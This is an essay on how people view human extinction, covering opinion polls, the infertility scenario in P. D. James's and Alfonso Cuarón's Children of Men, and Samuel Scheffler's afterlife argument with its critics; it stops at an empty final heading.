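# Public and Personal Attitudes Toward Human Extinction

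## What it means to ask people about human extinction

Suppose everyone now alive lives out a normal lifespan, but nobody has another child. After about a century the last person dies, and humanity goes extinct without a war, a plague or any early deaths.

This infertility scenario is roughly the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* and Alfonso Cuarón's film, and philosophers use it to find out how much people care that humanity goes on. Human extinction, whatever its cause, is the state in which no human is alive and none will ever live again. Psychologists run experiments on how bad people think extinction would be, pollsters ask whether people expect it, and people who argue about AI or the far future appeal to a common wish that it never happen.

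Researchers have studied whether people want humanity to continue by asking at least five different questions, and the answers differ depending on which question is asked.

### Five different questions

Researchers can ask people how likely they think extinction is. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans how likely they personally thought it was that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years. They explained that "extinct" meant no human being would ever live again. The median answer was 5%.

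Asking people how worried they are about extinction doesn't measure how likely they think it is. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 18% were very concerned, 27% were somewhat concerned and 18% were not sure. A respondent could be very concerned about a one-in-a-hundred chance, as many people are about house fires, and another who puts the chance at one in three might have stopped thinking about it years ago.

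Coleman and colleagues also asked their 251 participants whether it would be "good or bad if humanity went extinct" within the next century, which people can answer without having an opinion on whether extinction will happen. About 66% said bad, 27% said neither, and 7% said good.

When the same people ranked eight problems for society to work on, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transportation and car crashes. The form of the question seems to matter a great deal, because it is easier to call a problem a top priority when no others are listed. In a separate sample of 185 Americans who were asked about extinction risk alone, 63% agreed that reducing it should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

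Last, one can ask what people would give up. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans support making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows AI development. For many respondents, slower development may not be a sacrifice, because 53% in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and people who expect that lose little if it arrives later. Coleman and colleagues asked about money instead. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on reducing extinction risks and ought to spend 11%. That is a large sum, but it would come from the world's income, and participants did not have to pay any of the increase themselves.

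A person can consistently answer yes to some of these questions and no to others. Someone who thinks extinction would be the worst thing that could happen, but puts the chance of it at one in a billion, will call it very bad, not worry about it, and rank it below road repairs. Someone who thinks extinction is likely but unstoppable also has reason to rank it low, since effort spent on preventing it would be wasted.

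A similar gap appears in a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely and did not list AI. The "don't care" in the title overstates this result, because voters who put two other issues first at this election did not say whether the end of humanity would be acceptable. Fatalism probably explains only a small part of the gap, since 92% of the participants whom Coleman and colleagues asked thought some actions would reduce the risk at least slightly. Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, suggests that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect in their own lives. That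 is plausible, though the poll did not test it.

### Dying out and being extinct

Whether human extinction would be bad is really two questions. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process by which humanity dies out, from "Being Extinct", the condition of no people existing afterwards. The distinction is like the one between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death but feel nothing about no longer existing, or dread both.

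Dying out can involve billions of deaths, terror, or, if the process is slow, the loneliness of a last generation that grows old with nobody to look after it. Nearly everyone agrees that these are bad, but people disagree about whether extinction is bad for any further reason. On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early death it brings. On further-loss views, the absence of people is also bad, because of the lives that nobody will live or the projects that nobody will finish. Torres holds an equivalence view. Pro-extinctionists think that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most of them condemn any way of getting there that kills or hurts people.

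Surveys rarely separate the process of going extinct from the resulting absence of people. Most participants told Coleman and colleagues that they had pictured a catastrophe that caused great suffering and killed everyone alive. Participants thought a painful extinction was worse than a painless one, but on average they still considered the painless one bad. This is some evidence that they object to more than the pain, but only weak evidence that they object to the absence of people, because a painless catastrophe would still cut eight billion lives short.

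Infertility also removes the early deaths, so it is a better test than war or plague. Jonathan Schell's book on nuclear war, *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), compares two disasters. In one, a nuclear war kills most people, but a few million survive on a habitable planet and may in time repopulate it. In the other, a substance released into the environment sterilizes everyone and does no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day," Schell wrote, but the species would die out. He worried that nuclear war would bring both losses at once, and that people overwhelmed by the deaths of the living would never consider the loss of future generations.

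There is some experimental support for this, but it is patchy. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people whether going from a disaster that strikes 80% of humanity to one that strikes everyone is worse than going from no disaster to the 80% one. Among British participants, 23% said yes when the disaster killed its victims and 47% said yes when it sterilized them. Among Americans, the share rose from 19% to 29%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

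The infertility scenario still does not fully separate extinction from harm to living people. Schell's substance leaves people "otherwise" unharmed, but infertility causes harms of its own. Couples who wanted a baby cannot have one. The last cohort will reach eighty with no younger nurses, farmers or electricians, and will know for decades that this is coming. Someone who recoils from the scenario may be reacting to these harms, and an equivalence theorist could react just as strongly.

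Torres discusses a purer case, in which everyone freely decides not to have children, so no one's hopes of a family are frustrated. On an equivalence view, nothing about this is bad. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy in one person but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". The last generation would presumably still be lonely, so the case doesn't remove all harm to the living. It also has a drawback as a test of attitudes, because people must imagine a humanity that has lost interest in continuing, which may be harder to picture than one that is unable to continue.

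### Wanting, choosing and counting

A few terms from economics and moral philosophy recur throughout this subject.

A stated preference is what people say they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want. A man who tells a pollster that human survival matters more than anything, but has never given it any time or money, has stated one preference and may have revealed another. However, safety from extinction is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it, and one person's contribution hardly changes the total. People hold back from paying for public goods even when they sincerely want them. Inaction is therefore poor evidence of indifference to extinction, and weaker evidence than it would be for a preference between brands of coffee.

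Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. A 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, so by this measure it is better than saving one life for certain. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives in expectation if one counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate, which he calls conservative, that the future could hold at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. If one counts those lives too, the same reduction is worth ten billion lives.

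The next two positions disagree about whether possible future people count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. A child who is never conceived does not miss out, so the infertility scenario is bad only for the would-be parents and the last old people. The philosopher Jan Narveson reasons this way and concludes that we have no obligation to keep humanity going. Longtermism, by contrast, holds that effects on the far future, including how many people live in it, are a leading moral priority. A longtermist who accepts Bostrom's estimate might fund a watch for dangerous asteroids ahead of a hospital, even though the hospital would certainly save more of the people now alive.

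Surveys can support or undermine the descriptive claim that people want humanity to continue, but they don't settle the normative claim that it is good that humanity continues. Narveson could accept that 95% of people want humanity to survive and still keep his conclusion, as Sidgwick could keep his if only 5% did. The same person might also badly want there to be people in the year 3000, for much the same reasons that one wants an old family firm to last, and still doubt that anyone does wrong by letting humanity end.

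### How extinction became a subject

People have told stories about the end of the world for as long as there are records. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020) argues that these stories differ from the idea of human extinction because the end they describe has a moral, and either gods or souls survive it or creation starts over. The idea that humans might disappear forever, for no reason, while the physical universe continued without them is only a few centuries old.

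According to Moynihan, an assumption about value hindered the idea of human extinction more than a shortage of fossils did. Philosophers since antiquity had supposed that nature eventually realizes every real possibility, so anything lost would come back. In the decades around 1700, Robert Hooke and Edmond Halley accepted that catastrophes had wiped out whole populations of living things, but still assumed that humans would return after each one. When the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat left open whether humans would return, in 1750, a shocked reviewer demanded to know whether new inhabitants would repopulate the earth. Le Cat replied with a joke about the fossils that would amuse those inhabitants, "if there be any". As late as the 1830s, the geologist Charles Lyell could imagine the iguanodon returning to the woods. People had to stop assuming that nature would always contain minds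 and values before they could see losing them as a real loss.

Infertility was an early imagined cause of human extinction. In Moynihan's timeline, Montesquieu wrote in 1721 of humanity dying out because it could no longer reproduce, a generation before the first naturalistic speculations about extinction in the 1750s. By the 1770s, the Baron d'Holbach was writing that if the earth were destroyed, our species would disappear irreversibly with it. Fiction followed, with Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville's story of a last man in 1805 and Mary Shelley's *The Last Man*, about a pandemic, in 1826.

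*Elites Against Extinction*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, criticizes Moynihan for presenting the discovery as a triumph of Enlightenment reason and for never using the word "eugenics" in the 424 pages of his book *X-Risk*. The criticism seems fair with regard to motives, since some of those who worried about the future of the species were worried about which people would make it up, but it casts less doubt on the dates in his history.

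Until the middle of the twentieth century, human extinction was mostly a subject for novelists and astronomers. Nuclear weapons made it a policy question. Schell's book was a bestseller, and many people read his argument about sterility and unborn generations as part of a case against nuclear weapons. The Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) notes in *Today's debates on climate and species extinction can take inspiration from the nuclear age* that people usually remember the book for inspiring the activists of the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, who wanted to halt the arms race.

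Researchers were slow to ask the public about human extinction, and they first asked how likely it was. Schubert and colleagues found two earlier surveys, in which a slight majority doubted that humanity would ever go extinct and most of the rest thought extinction was at least 500 years away. They found no studies of how bad people thought it would be before their own in 2019. They first asked 183 Americans a yes-or-no question about whether human extinction would be bad, and 143 (78%) said it would. When Coleman and colleagues later added "neither good nor bad" to the choices, the share who picked "bad" was closer to two thirds. The samples differ, but some of the 78% might have chosen a neutral answer if they had been offered one.

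## The childless world in P. D. James's novel and Alfonso Cuarón's film

The English crime writer P. D. James imagined the infertility scenario in detail almost three decades before psychologists began asking people how bad extinction would be. In *Reasons for writing*, an interview in The Christian Century, she traced the idea to a book review. The reviewer described a steep fall in Western men's fertility, and added that many forms of life have died out and that humans might too. James wondered "what sort of England" there would be 25 years after a year in which no baby was born anywhere.

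### England in 2021

James's *The Children of Men* (1992) opens on 1 January 2021 with a diary entry by Theo Faron, a divorced Oxford historian who turns fifty that day. The youngest person in the world, a man of 25, has just died in a pub brawl in a suburb of Buenos Aires. British state radio reports his death in a couple of sentences at the end of the nine o'clock news.

No woman has given birth since 1995, which people call Year Omega, and nobody has found out why. Even the frozen sperm in laboratories has stopped working. Governments promised to share any cure, but they soon made their research secret and spied on one another's. People kept hoping until 2008, when the boys born in 1995 were old enough for doctors to test and none was fertile. Suicides rose that year. Many others suffered from lasting weariness, depression, minor infections and headaches.

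People in James's novel also cleared away whatever reminded them of children. They turned playgrounds into lawns and flower beds and took children's books off library shelves. For about a decade, many women pushed expensive, lifelike dolls in prams, and some held funerals for broken ones. The craze is mostly over by 2021, but Theo still meets a woman with a doll in a pram outside a museum. A second woman stops to admire the doll, then swings it by the legs and smashes its face against a wall. Other people dress up kittens and have them christened.

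Theo's cousin Xan Lyppiatt rules the country as Warden of England. He has abolished democracy and promises people freedom from fear, want and boredom. Golf is free and the state pays for massages. Xan has also opened national pornography shops to revive people's waning interest in sex. Healthy women under 45 must have a fertility examination every six months. Young foreigners called Sojourners do menial work until the state sends them home at sixty, and convicts go to a penal colony on the Isle of Man, where gangs rule. The old and frail are drowned in a mass ceremony called the Quietus, and some of them do not go willingly. Television shows it as white-clad pensioners singing on a boat at dusk, and the state pays a pension to the relatives of those who die.

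The plot begins when Julian, a former student of Theo's, asks him to press Xan for reforms on behalf of five dissidents. Xan refuses. Months later Theo learns that Julian is pregnant, and he goes on the run with the group. Julian gives birth to a boy in a shack. Theo shoots Xan dead and puts on his ring of office.

### Britain in 2027

Alfonso Cuarón never read the novel. According to The Independent, he and his co-writer Timothy Sexton kept the main characters' names, the British setting and the worldwide infertility, and dropped the rest. They had thought the premise fit only for a B-movie until the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave them a way to approach it.

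Cuarón's film, released in 2006, takes place in 2027, when humans have been infertile for 18 years. Like the novel, it starts with the death of the youngest person alive, 18-year-old Diego Ricardo, but here people crowd round the television in a London coffee shop to hear the news, and the whole world mourns. SlashFilm's *Alfonso Cuarón Had Little Interest In Children Of Men Until Tragedy Struck* compares the scenes to the mourning for Princess Diana. Minutes into the film, a bomb destroys the coffee shop.

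In Cuarón's film, other countries have collapsed, and Britain survives as a police state that hunts refugees, cages them on the street and ships them to camps. The Quietus, a public ceremony in the novel, is a suicide kit for use at home in the film. Its slogan is "You Decide When," which the literary scholar Anthony Shoplik quotes in Genealogies of Modernity's *The (Newest) Population Problem*.

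The film's Theo is a civil servant and former activist whose young son has died. The Fishes, an armed group that fights for refugees' rights, recruit him to get a young African refugee named Kee to the coast. Kee is pregnant and hopes to reach the Human Project, a group of scientists said to be working on a cure. Some of the Fishes would rather keep her baby as a symbol for their uprising. Kee gives birth to a girl in a refugee camp, and the next day the army attacks it. As Theo leads mother and child out of a building under fire, the baby cries, and the soldiers and the rebels stop shooting to look at her. Then someone fires and the battle resumes. Theo rows Kee out to sea and dies of a gunshot wound as the Human Project's ship comes into view.

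### How much the missing future explains

James and Cuarón start from the same premise and even the same event but make nearly opposite predictions. James's English people are tired and obedient, while Cuarón's are frantic and many of them are armed. This is partly because Cuarón's film is set 18 years after the last birth, when there are still plenty of people in their twenties and thirties to fight. James's England has also had violent years. Julian's parents died in race riots in 2002, and gangs of Omegas, as people call the generation born in 1995, still ambush drivers at night. Xan's police are partly responsible for the quiet in her novel. NYU's medical humanities site quotes a character's remark that man "without hope of a future" becomes a beast, which fits Cuarón's Britain better than James's England.

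James connects much of the weariness directly to the missing future. Theo writes that without posterity, the pleasures of the mind and senses sometimes seem to him "pathetic and crumbling defences". His students can't see the point of their courses, and he calls history "the least rewarding discipline for a dying species". He thinks it was once reasonable to suffer for a more just society, but "not in a world with no future". Samuel Scheffler builds a philosophical argument on passages like these, and one objection to it starts from Theo. A reviewer quoted in Book Marks' *Feel, feel, feel. Even if what you feel is pain* reads the novel similarly, as a picture of a world where "providing for posterity has ceased to give life its point". In *Limitations of solidarity in P. D. James' The Children of Men*, Weiss (2018) extends this to politics, arguing that the sense of an ending has drained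 people's energy, so they let a dictator rule them, and most think he means well.

However, the novel gives many other causes. Theo says that people are "outraged and demoralised less by the impending end of our species" than by their failure to discover why it is happening. On that account, much of the misery is humiliation, and an explanation for the infertility would relieve some of it even without a cure. The suicides of 2008 were mostly among the middle-aged, who knew that they would have to look after everyone older with no new generation to follow them. Kirkus Reviews likewise attributes the public's approval of Xan to fear of growing old with no one to provide for them. Theo even traces much of the loss of interest in sex to the early 1990s, before Omega.

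The women who push dolls in prams seem to do so mainly out of grief. A woman who badly wanted a baby and couldn't have one might do the same even if every other couple in the street had children, so the behaviour doesn't show that she cares about humanity's distant future.

A few of James's characters hardly mind. Xan has never felt the ennui, and Theo puts this down to egotism or a lack of imagination. A professor who studies fossils finds it odd that anyone is surprised, given how many species have gone extinct, and asks what wine the college will serve with the grouse. Theo's old tutor Jasper is glad to be rid of young people and their music. He becomes frightened as he ages, but his worry is that the power to his country house will fail.

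In the film, Miriam, a former midwife, speaks most plainly about the missing children: "As the sound of the playgrounds faded, the despair set in." She misses the children who should be there now, not the people of later centuries. A conversation between Theo and his cousin Nigel, an official who rescues great works of art, comes closer to the loss of those later people. Theo asks how Nigel keeps going when nobody will be there to look at the art in a hundred years, and Nigel answers that he just doesn't think about it.

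Most of what is frightening in the film comes from politics. In The Stranger's *Politics Bible Stories and Hope* (2006), Cuarón said he had no interest in making science fiction. He saw infertility as a metaphor for "the fading sense of hope" and used it to explore what was shaping the twenty-first century, above all immigration and the environment. With the cages, he was therefore commenting on 2006, not forecasting what childlessness does to a country. He added that "none of this was in the book", which is not quite right, because the novel includes the Sojourners. Nobody in the film learns what caused the infertility. Viewers sometimes supply their own cause, as Kalder (2023) does in blaming an ecological catastrophe.

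### Other fictional endings

Brian Aldiss's novel *Greybeard* (1964) is set further into a childless future, beginning about fifty years after a nuclear accident sterilized humans and many other mammals. Its hero and his wife, both 56, are among the youngest people they know. Kalder argues that this makes the novel more honest than Cuarón's film, whose lead is a fit man of about forty. Frailty matters far more in Aldiss's world. Villagers put up with a petty tyrant because he protects them, and they fear stoats, which can still breed. Aldiss also describes a loss of will much like the one in James's novel. Once people realize that no children will inherit their work, they maintain only what they need to survive, and the economy collapses.

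His most distinctive prediction is about the last children. At first the authorities gather them in special centres with "three psychiatrists to every child". Then countries go to war over them. Decades later, one village keeps a handful of mutant children and puts them on show as a treat, and the first healthy youth the hero meets is a con man's sex slave. James develops the same idea differently with her Omegas, whom adults spoil and fear. Both authors assume people would value the last children enormously, and neither thinks this would be good for the children.

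In Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* (1985), births are rare but have not stopped. Humanity still has a future, yet the shortage leads to a dictatorship that enslaves fertile women. Tyranny in a novel about a childless world is therefore weak evidence about what losing the future does, because a novelist can imagine tyranny arising from a shortage of births alone.

In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957), people face extinction from radiation rather than infertility, and they know roughly when they will die. A nuclear war has killed the people of the northern hemisphere, and the radioactive dust will reach Melbourne within months. Most of Shute's characters stay at their jobs. A heavy drinker takes up shorthand and typing, and a young couple with a baby plan their garden for years they will not live to see. In the last weeks the government hands out suicide pills.

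Anyone who expects people without a future to lose interest in their projects has to explain the young mother's garden in Shute's novel. One could answer that she is pretending there will be a next year, which would mean she still needs a future and has invented one. Or the time may be too short, because people can keep up a routine for six months that they would drop over twenty-five years. Shute's characters also have no ageing population to support, and they all die early. His setting therefore differs from James's in at least three ways, and comparing the two can't show which of them matters.

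### What a story can be evidence of

Novelists write what they think would happen, or sometimes only what they think would make a good book. James told The Christian Century that she wanted her novel to be exciting and to address how society treats the old and how preachers popularize religion. It became "something of a Christian fable" without her planning it. Those aims explain the Quietus and the television evangelists at least as well as any theory of how people respond to extinction. Kalder notes that Aldiss had lost custody of his children in a divorce when he wrote *Greybeard*, which may be one reason its children suffer so much.

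For the sake of plot, these stories also depart from the scenario they are supposed to test. James and Cuarón both introduce a pregnancy, and Aldiss's hero eventually finds healthy young people, so none of the three follows a childless humanity to its last death. This may be some evidence that people want humanity to continue, since authors who choose this premise seem reluctant to follow it through to extinction. But it is just as likely that a story in which the characters grow old and nothing can be done is hard to write and even harder to sell.

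Aldiss and James both expected people to stop maintaining what no one would inherit, and their agreement deserves a little weight. Readers have found this believable for decades, which suggests something about what they expect of other people. But people can be wrong about how others behave, or about how they themselves would.

Audience reactions to Cuarón's film, unlike its plot, are real events, but it is hard to tell what people were reacting to. American cinema audiences polled by CinemaScore gave the film an average grade of B−, although critics loved it, but a grade covers the camerawork and the gloom as well as the premise. Cuarón left the ending open so that audiences would draw their own conclusion. He told The Stranger that the viewers who took a pessimistic view tended to be older, and he thought this was because his generation felt guilty about the state of the world. This was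 his impression from talking to people about the film, and guilt about the world in 2006 is different from sorrow at the end of humanity.

The ceasefire scene looks most like a response to human survival. Shoplik thinks it moves people because the soldiers see that their own lives are bound up with the child's. He calls her "the heiress to all human history", which suggests that the audience cares about the continuation of the species. But he also says the scene is about the dignity and worth of human life, which viewers could feel about any baby, and most people would be moved by a newborn carried through gunfire in an ordinary war film. Cuarón also deliberately echoes the Nativity, with sacred music by John Tavener. To find out what the infertility contributes, one would have to show the scene to two audiences and tell only one that the world had no other children.

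Stories are still useful for deciding what to ask. "Would people mind if humanity died out?" is vague, and James breaks it into researchable questions, such as whether people would go on studying history, or whether the middle-aged would be more distressed than the old. Vivid detail may also help readers notice feelings that a one-line survey question would not bring out, although it can also create feelings that they didn't have before.

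People can easily start treating a story used this way as evidence of how a society would behave. On a University of North Carolina course blog, a student describes a first-year seminar on the philosophy of death in which the class watched *Children of Men* while learning how society would respond to being the last generation. The student lists the responses, including a loss of interest in improving society and a loss of law and order, as what happens when people know humanity will die out. A class that had read *On the Beach* might have reached a different conclusion, because people in that novel go to work and plan their gardens.

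## Samuel Scheffler's argument from the infertility scenario

Most people take for granted that others will go on living after they die. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) calls this survival of others the collective afterlife and argues that much of what people value depends on it. The term has no religious meaning. Scheffler doesn't believe that anyone survives their own death, and he writes mainly for readers who agree. His lectures became the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), which includes comments by four other philosophers and his replies.

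### The argument in six steps

Scheffler doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. This doomsday scenario would dismay you, although you would never see the asteroid. You therefore care about some things that you will not experience.
2. Much of your dismay would be about family and friends, who would die suddenly and early. The infertility scenario removes this worry, because nobody in it dies early.
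3. People would still find the infertility scenario catastrophic. They would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. This is the afterlife conjecture.
4. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon anyway, and this fact does not have the same effect. World leaders hold no crisis meetings about it.
5. The only difference between the infertile world and the ordinary one is that in the infertile world nobody new comes into existence.
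6. People's ability to value things therefore depends more on the existence of strangers not yet born than on their own survival, or even the survival of the people they love. In this respect, the strangers matter more to them.

Scheffler means that people can expect their own deaths and carry on much as before, but could not do so if they expected humanity to end. He isn't claiming that they would generally work harder to save unborn strangers than to save themselves. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Death and the Afterlife* calls the contrast between personal death and human extinction one of the most interesting parts of the book, since many people have given up hope of personal immortality and still find their work and relationships significant.

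Scheffler does think that people would sometimes choose humanity's survival over their own. He says he would without hesitation choose a shorter life, after which humanity goes on, over a longer life as the only person on earth. This is mostly because a life alone would seem worthless to him. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book, suggested a variant in which you live to old age and humanity perishes when you die. This removes the loneliness, but everyone else dies early, the complication that the infertility scenario avoids.

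Scheffler's argument depends mainly on the afterlife conjecture, which he doesn't try to prove. He says that he finds it plausible, hopes his audience will too, and then writes "let me just stipulate" that it is true. He considers two other explanations for the gloom in an infertile world. The first is shock, because people have always known that they will die but grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler replies that a generation raised to know it was the last would probably lack confidence in its activities from the start. The second is fear of growing old with nobody to help. In response, he imagines robots that look after the last old people perfectly, and finds it "incredible" that everyone could then contemplate the end of humanity calmly.

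Both replies rest on what seems likely to Scheffler. The reply about robots is stronger, because it is hard to believe that good nursing would make people indifferent to human extinction. But it shows only that some distress would remain, whereas the conjecture is that people would lose interest in much of what they do.

### Which activities would lose their point

Scheffler thinks a project is especially vulnerable if it may not succeed for a long time, or if its value comes from helping many people over a long period. Cancer research, much of engineering and most attempts to reform institutions have both features. For example, campaigning for a constitution that will work better in fifty years would do little good if the country's youngest citizen will be fifty by then.

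Cancer research is a less clear case than Scheffler suggests. Cancer mostly affects older people, and the population of an infertile world would get older every year. A cure found twenty years after the last birth could still help a great many patients. The research would lose its beneficiaries in the distant future, who may be the majority, but a researcher could reasonably continue for decades.

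Traditions also depend on successors, since people use traditions to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) gives the examples of studying the Talmud and cooking Cajun food. People who do these things usually hope that others will continue them. In an infertile world, the food would taste the same, but that hope would be gone.

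It is harder to say whether art and scholarship would still seem worthwhile in the infertility scenario. A novelist may be writing for readers a century from now, or because she enjoys working out the plot. Scheffler asks, without claiming to know, whether a historian would still want to do his planned research on Bulgarian military history, and whether he would be making a mistake if he gave it up. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, imagines an artist named Alice who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. While she is working, she learns that humanity has become infertile. Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to value the work less, because the same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much.

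Scheffler could answer that Alice is taking part in a tradition of sculpture that now has no future, but that is probably a small part of why anyone carves ice for an evening. The example suggests that art depends on the future to the extent that the artist was aiming at it, which varies greatly from artist to artist.

Food, sex and the enjoyment of nature seem least likely to lose their point, and Scheffler relies most heavily on James here, whose characters lose interest even in these. He suggests that people think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations, so an excellent meal might mean less to them if the chain were about to end. He expects some people to find this implausible, and it does seem implausible for a meal, since great sadness often stops people from enjoying their dinner without making the dinner pointless.

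Scheffler himself names several exceptions. People would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship might matter more than before, since people would need comfort. But friends also need interests outside the friendship, many of which might fade. Games might be another exception, since putting a hotel on a Monopoly square never mattered outside the game, and so the end of humanity cannot make it matter less. But people may like games as a break from things that really matter, and Scheffler wonders whether anyone would want that break when so little else mattered.

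### Predicting despair and justifying it

Scheffler distinguishes three claims about whether people in an infertile world would lose heart and whether they would be right to. The attitudinal dependency thesis is psychological: if people lost confidence that humanity had a future, many things would matter less to them. The evaluative dependency thesis is that those things are valuable only if humanity has a future. The justificatory dependency thesis is that people have good reason to care about them only if humanity has a future. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the psychological claim.

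To show that people implicitly accept the other two claims, Scheffler imagines an all-powerful being that offers to revive everyone's enthusiasm, either by giving humanity a future again or by handing out a drug that makes people falsely believe it has one. Most people would consider the drug a poor substitute. Scheffler takes this to show that they think the value of their activities depends on humanity actually having a future. He acknowledges that they could be wrong. He finds that hard to believe about cancer research, but is less certain about intellectual work.

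Scheffler's conclusion that people depend more on unborn strangers than on their own survival requires only that his psychological prediction be true. If people would despair, they are dependent in this way even if they ought not to despair. However, Scheffler also wants to give people a reason to protect future generations, for example by dealing with climate change and nuclear weapons, because they themselves need those generations. This reason is much weaker if the despair would be a mistake. Similarly, someone who panics on safe aeroplanes has some reason to take the train, but could also try to overcome the fear.

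### Strangers and the people we love

Scheffler presents his conclusion as a limit on human egoism. According to the philosopher Mark Johnston's review of the book in Boston Review, Wolf and Frankfurt replied that it shows something closer to the opposite, because if the end of humanity would ruin someone's life, that person has a selfish reason to hope it doesn't happen. Scheffler answered that the word "egoism" is not very important, because it would still be remarkable if the existence of strangers mattered more to people than their own survival.

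That answer does not solve another problem that Johnston raises. People may need to believe only that humanity will last a few generations after them. If so, they have no selfish reason to mind a disaster in the year 3000, and concern about it would have to come from ordinary benevolence.

Johnston also doubts that the strangers matter more. The Big Bang was necessary for everything anybody values, yet nobody concludes that it matters more to them than their children do. Scheffler had anticipated a version of this objection that used oxygen as its example. He replied that people care about humanity's future for its own sake, and that they would see its loss as a reason to think their work pointless, whereas a shortage of oxygen would only stop them from working. This reply distinguishes humanity's future from oxygen, but it doesn't show that people care about humanity's future more than they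 care about their children.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that the comparison is flawed. A traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water can manage on the oranges if she loses the apples. If she then loses the oranges too, she dies. It would be a mistake to conclude that the oranges were more valuable, because she could have lost them first and survived on the apples. People in an infertile world lack both long lives and successors. Their despair shows how bad it is to lack both, but it can't show which they would miss more.

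Hiller thinks a better test would be to ask people whether they would exchange the world as it is for one in which everyone now alive lives indefinitely but has no successors. He suspects that many would accept. Scheffler could reply with his argument, from the same book, that personal immortality would also undermine people's confidence in what they value. If he is right, very long lives are a poor substitute for successors. But then the conclusion that we rank strangers above ourselves depends on a second controversial claim, about immortality.

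Johnston suggests a test in which everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can free them, but if you do, a device will wipe out humanity after your loved ones have all died natural deaths. He says even this test is not quite fair, because future people outnumber your loved ones so heavily that a little benevolence toward each future person could decide the choice. He tries to even up the numbers by making your own infertile tribe half of humanity, and then admits that he doesn't know what he would choose. He also expects people to guess wrongly about themselves, in ways that make them look good.

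These objections seem to defeat the claim that unborn strangers matter more to people than their loved ones do. They do not refute the more modest idea that people rely on humanity having a future more than they notice, but that idea still depends on the afterlife conjecture being roughly true.

### What would still be worth doing

Wolf and Frankfurt thought that more of what people value would survive than Scheffler supposes. Frankfurt's examples include friendship and making art, which people find fulfilling in themselves. Wolf argued that personal relationships might become more important, and that people might find solidarity in recognizing that they shared the same situation. Altshuler notes that Scheffler grants that many projects might keep their value. The dispute is mostly over how many would and how much of their value they would keep, which is partly an empirical question.

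Timmerman asks how people ought to react, rather than how they would. He argues that enough worthwhile projects would remain to make up for the ones that infertility ruins, provided that society keeps functioning and most people have many years left. Most jobs already serve people who are alive now. There would also be new work, such as for therapists and for advisers who help people change careers. People could stop making sacrifices for later generations, such as limiting how much they drive and fly. Above all, they could fight poverty. Timmerman thinks that someone with a moderate disposable income can save hundreds of lives by giving to the most effective charities, while most cancer researchers make a small contribution that somebody else would have made.

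Some of this is persuasive, especially the point about jobs. A bus driver or a dentist would have nearly as much reason to go to work the day after the announcement as the day before. But Timmerman's best example would weaken with time, because many of the people charities save are young children, and within two decades there would be no young children. Scheffler could add that the people charities rescue would have less to live for than they do now. That reply assumes the point in dispute, though, and starving people would be unlikely to find it convincing.

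Timmerman doesn't think people should be cheerful about infertility. He compares them to a family that spends years studying art for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. The family goes cycling and sees Versailles instead, and has a better holiday than planned, but is still right to be sorry about the Louvre. He also thinks people could reasonably mourn the loss of future generations even if it left nobody worse off, because the world would contain far less good than they had expected.

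James's hero, Theo, fits Scheffler's argument poorly. The Philosophers' Magazine points out that he is bored and numb before the infertility begins and about as numb afterwards. He recovers because he falls in love with Julian, and hope for posterity has little to do with it. Scheffler can reply that one cold man is little evidence about everyone else, and that he never gave James's speculations any "special authority". However, the passages Scheffler quotes about universal weariness come from Theo, who may be seeing his own long-standing numbness in everyone around him.

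Shiffrin mostly accepts the afterlife conjecture but explains it differently. According to a reader's notes on her comment, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she thinks the loss of a general human practice would dismay people more than the loss of their particular projects. Someone who dislikes opera might still be sorry that nobody would ever again love anything the way opera fans love opera. Scheffler could agree with much of this. He says people want humanity to survive even though they know its values will change, in some ways they would not welcome.

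Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, similarly gives more weight to people's attachment to humanity than to what they contribute to it. This could explain why someone with no long-term projects might be appalled by the infertility scenario. This view also makes the concern less dependent on the conjecture, because people can be deeply attached to something and keep working after they lose it.

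### The last generation

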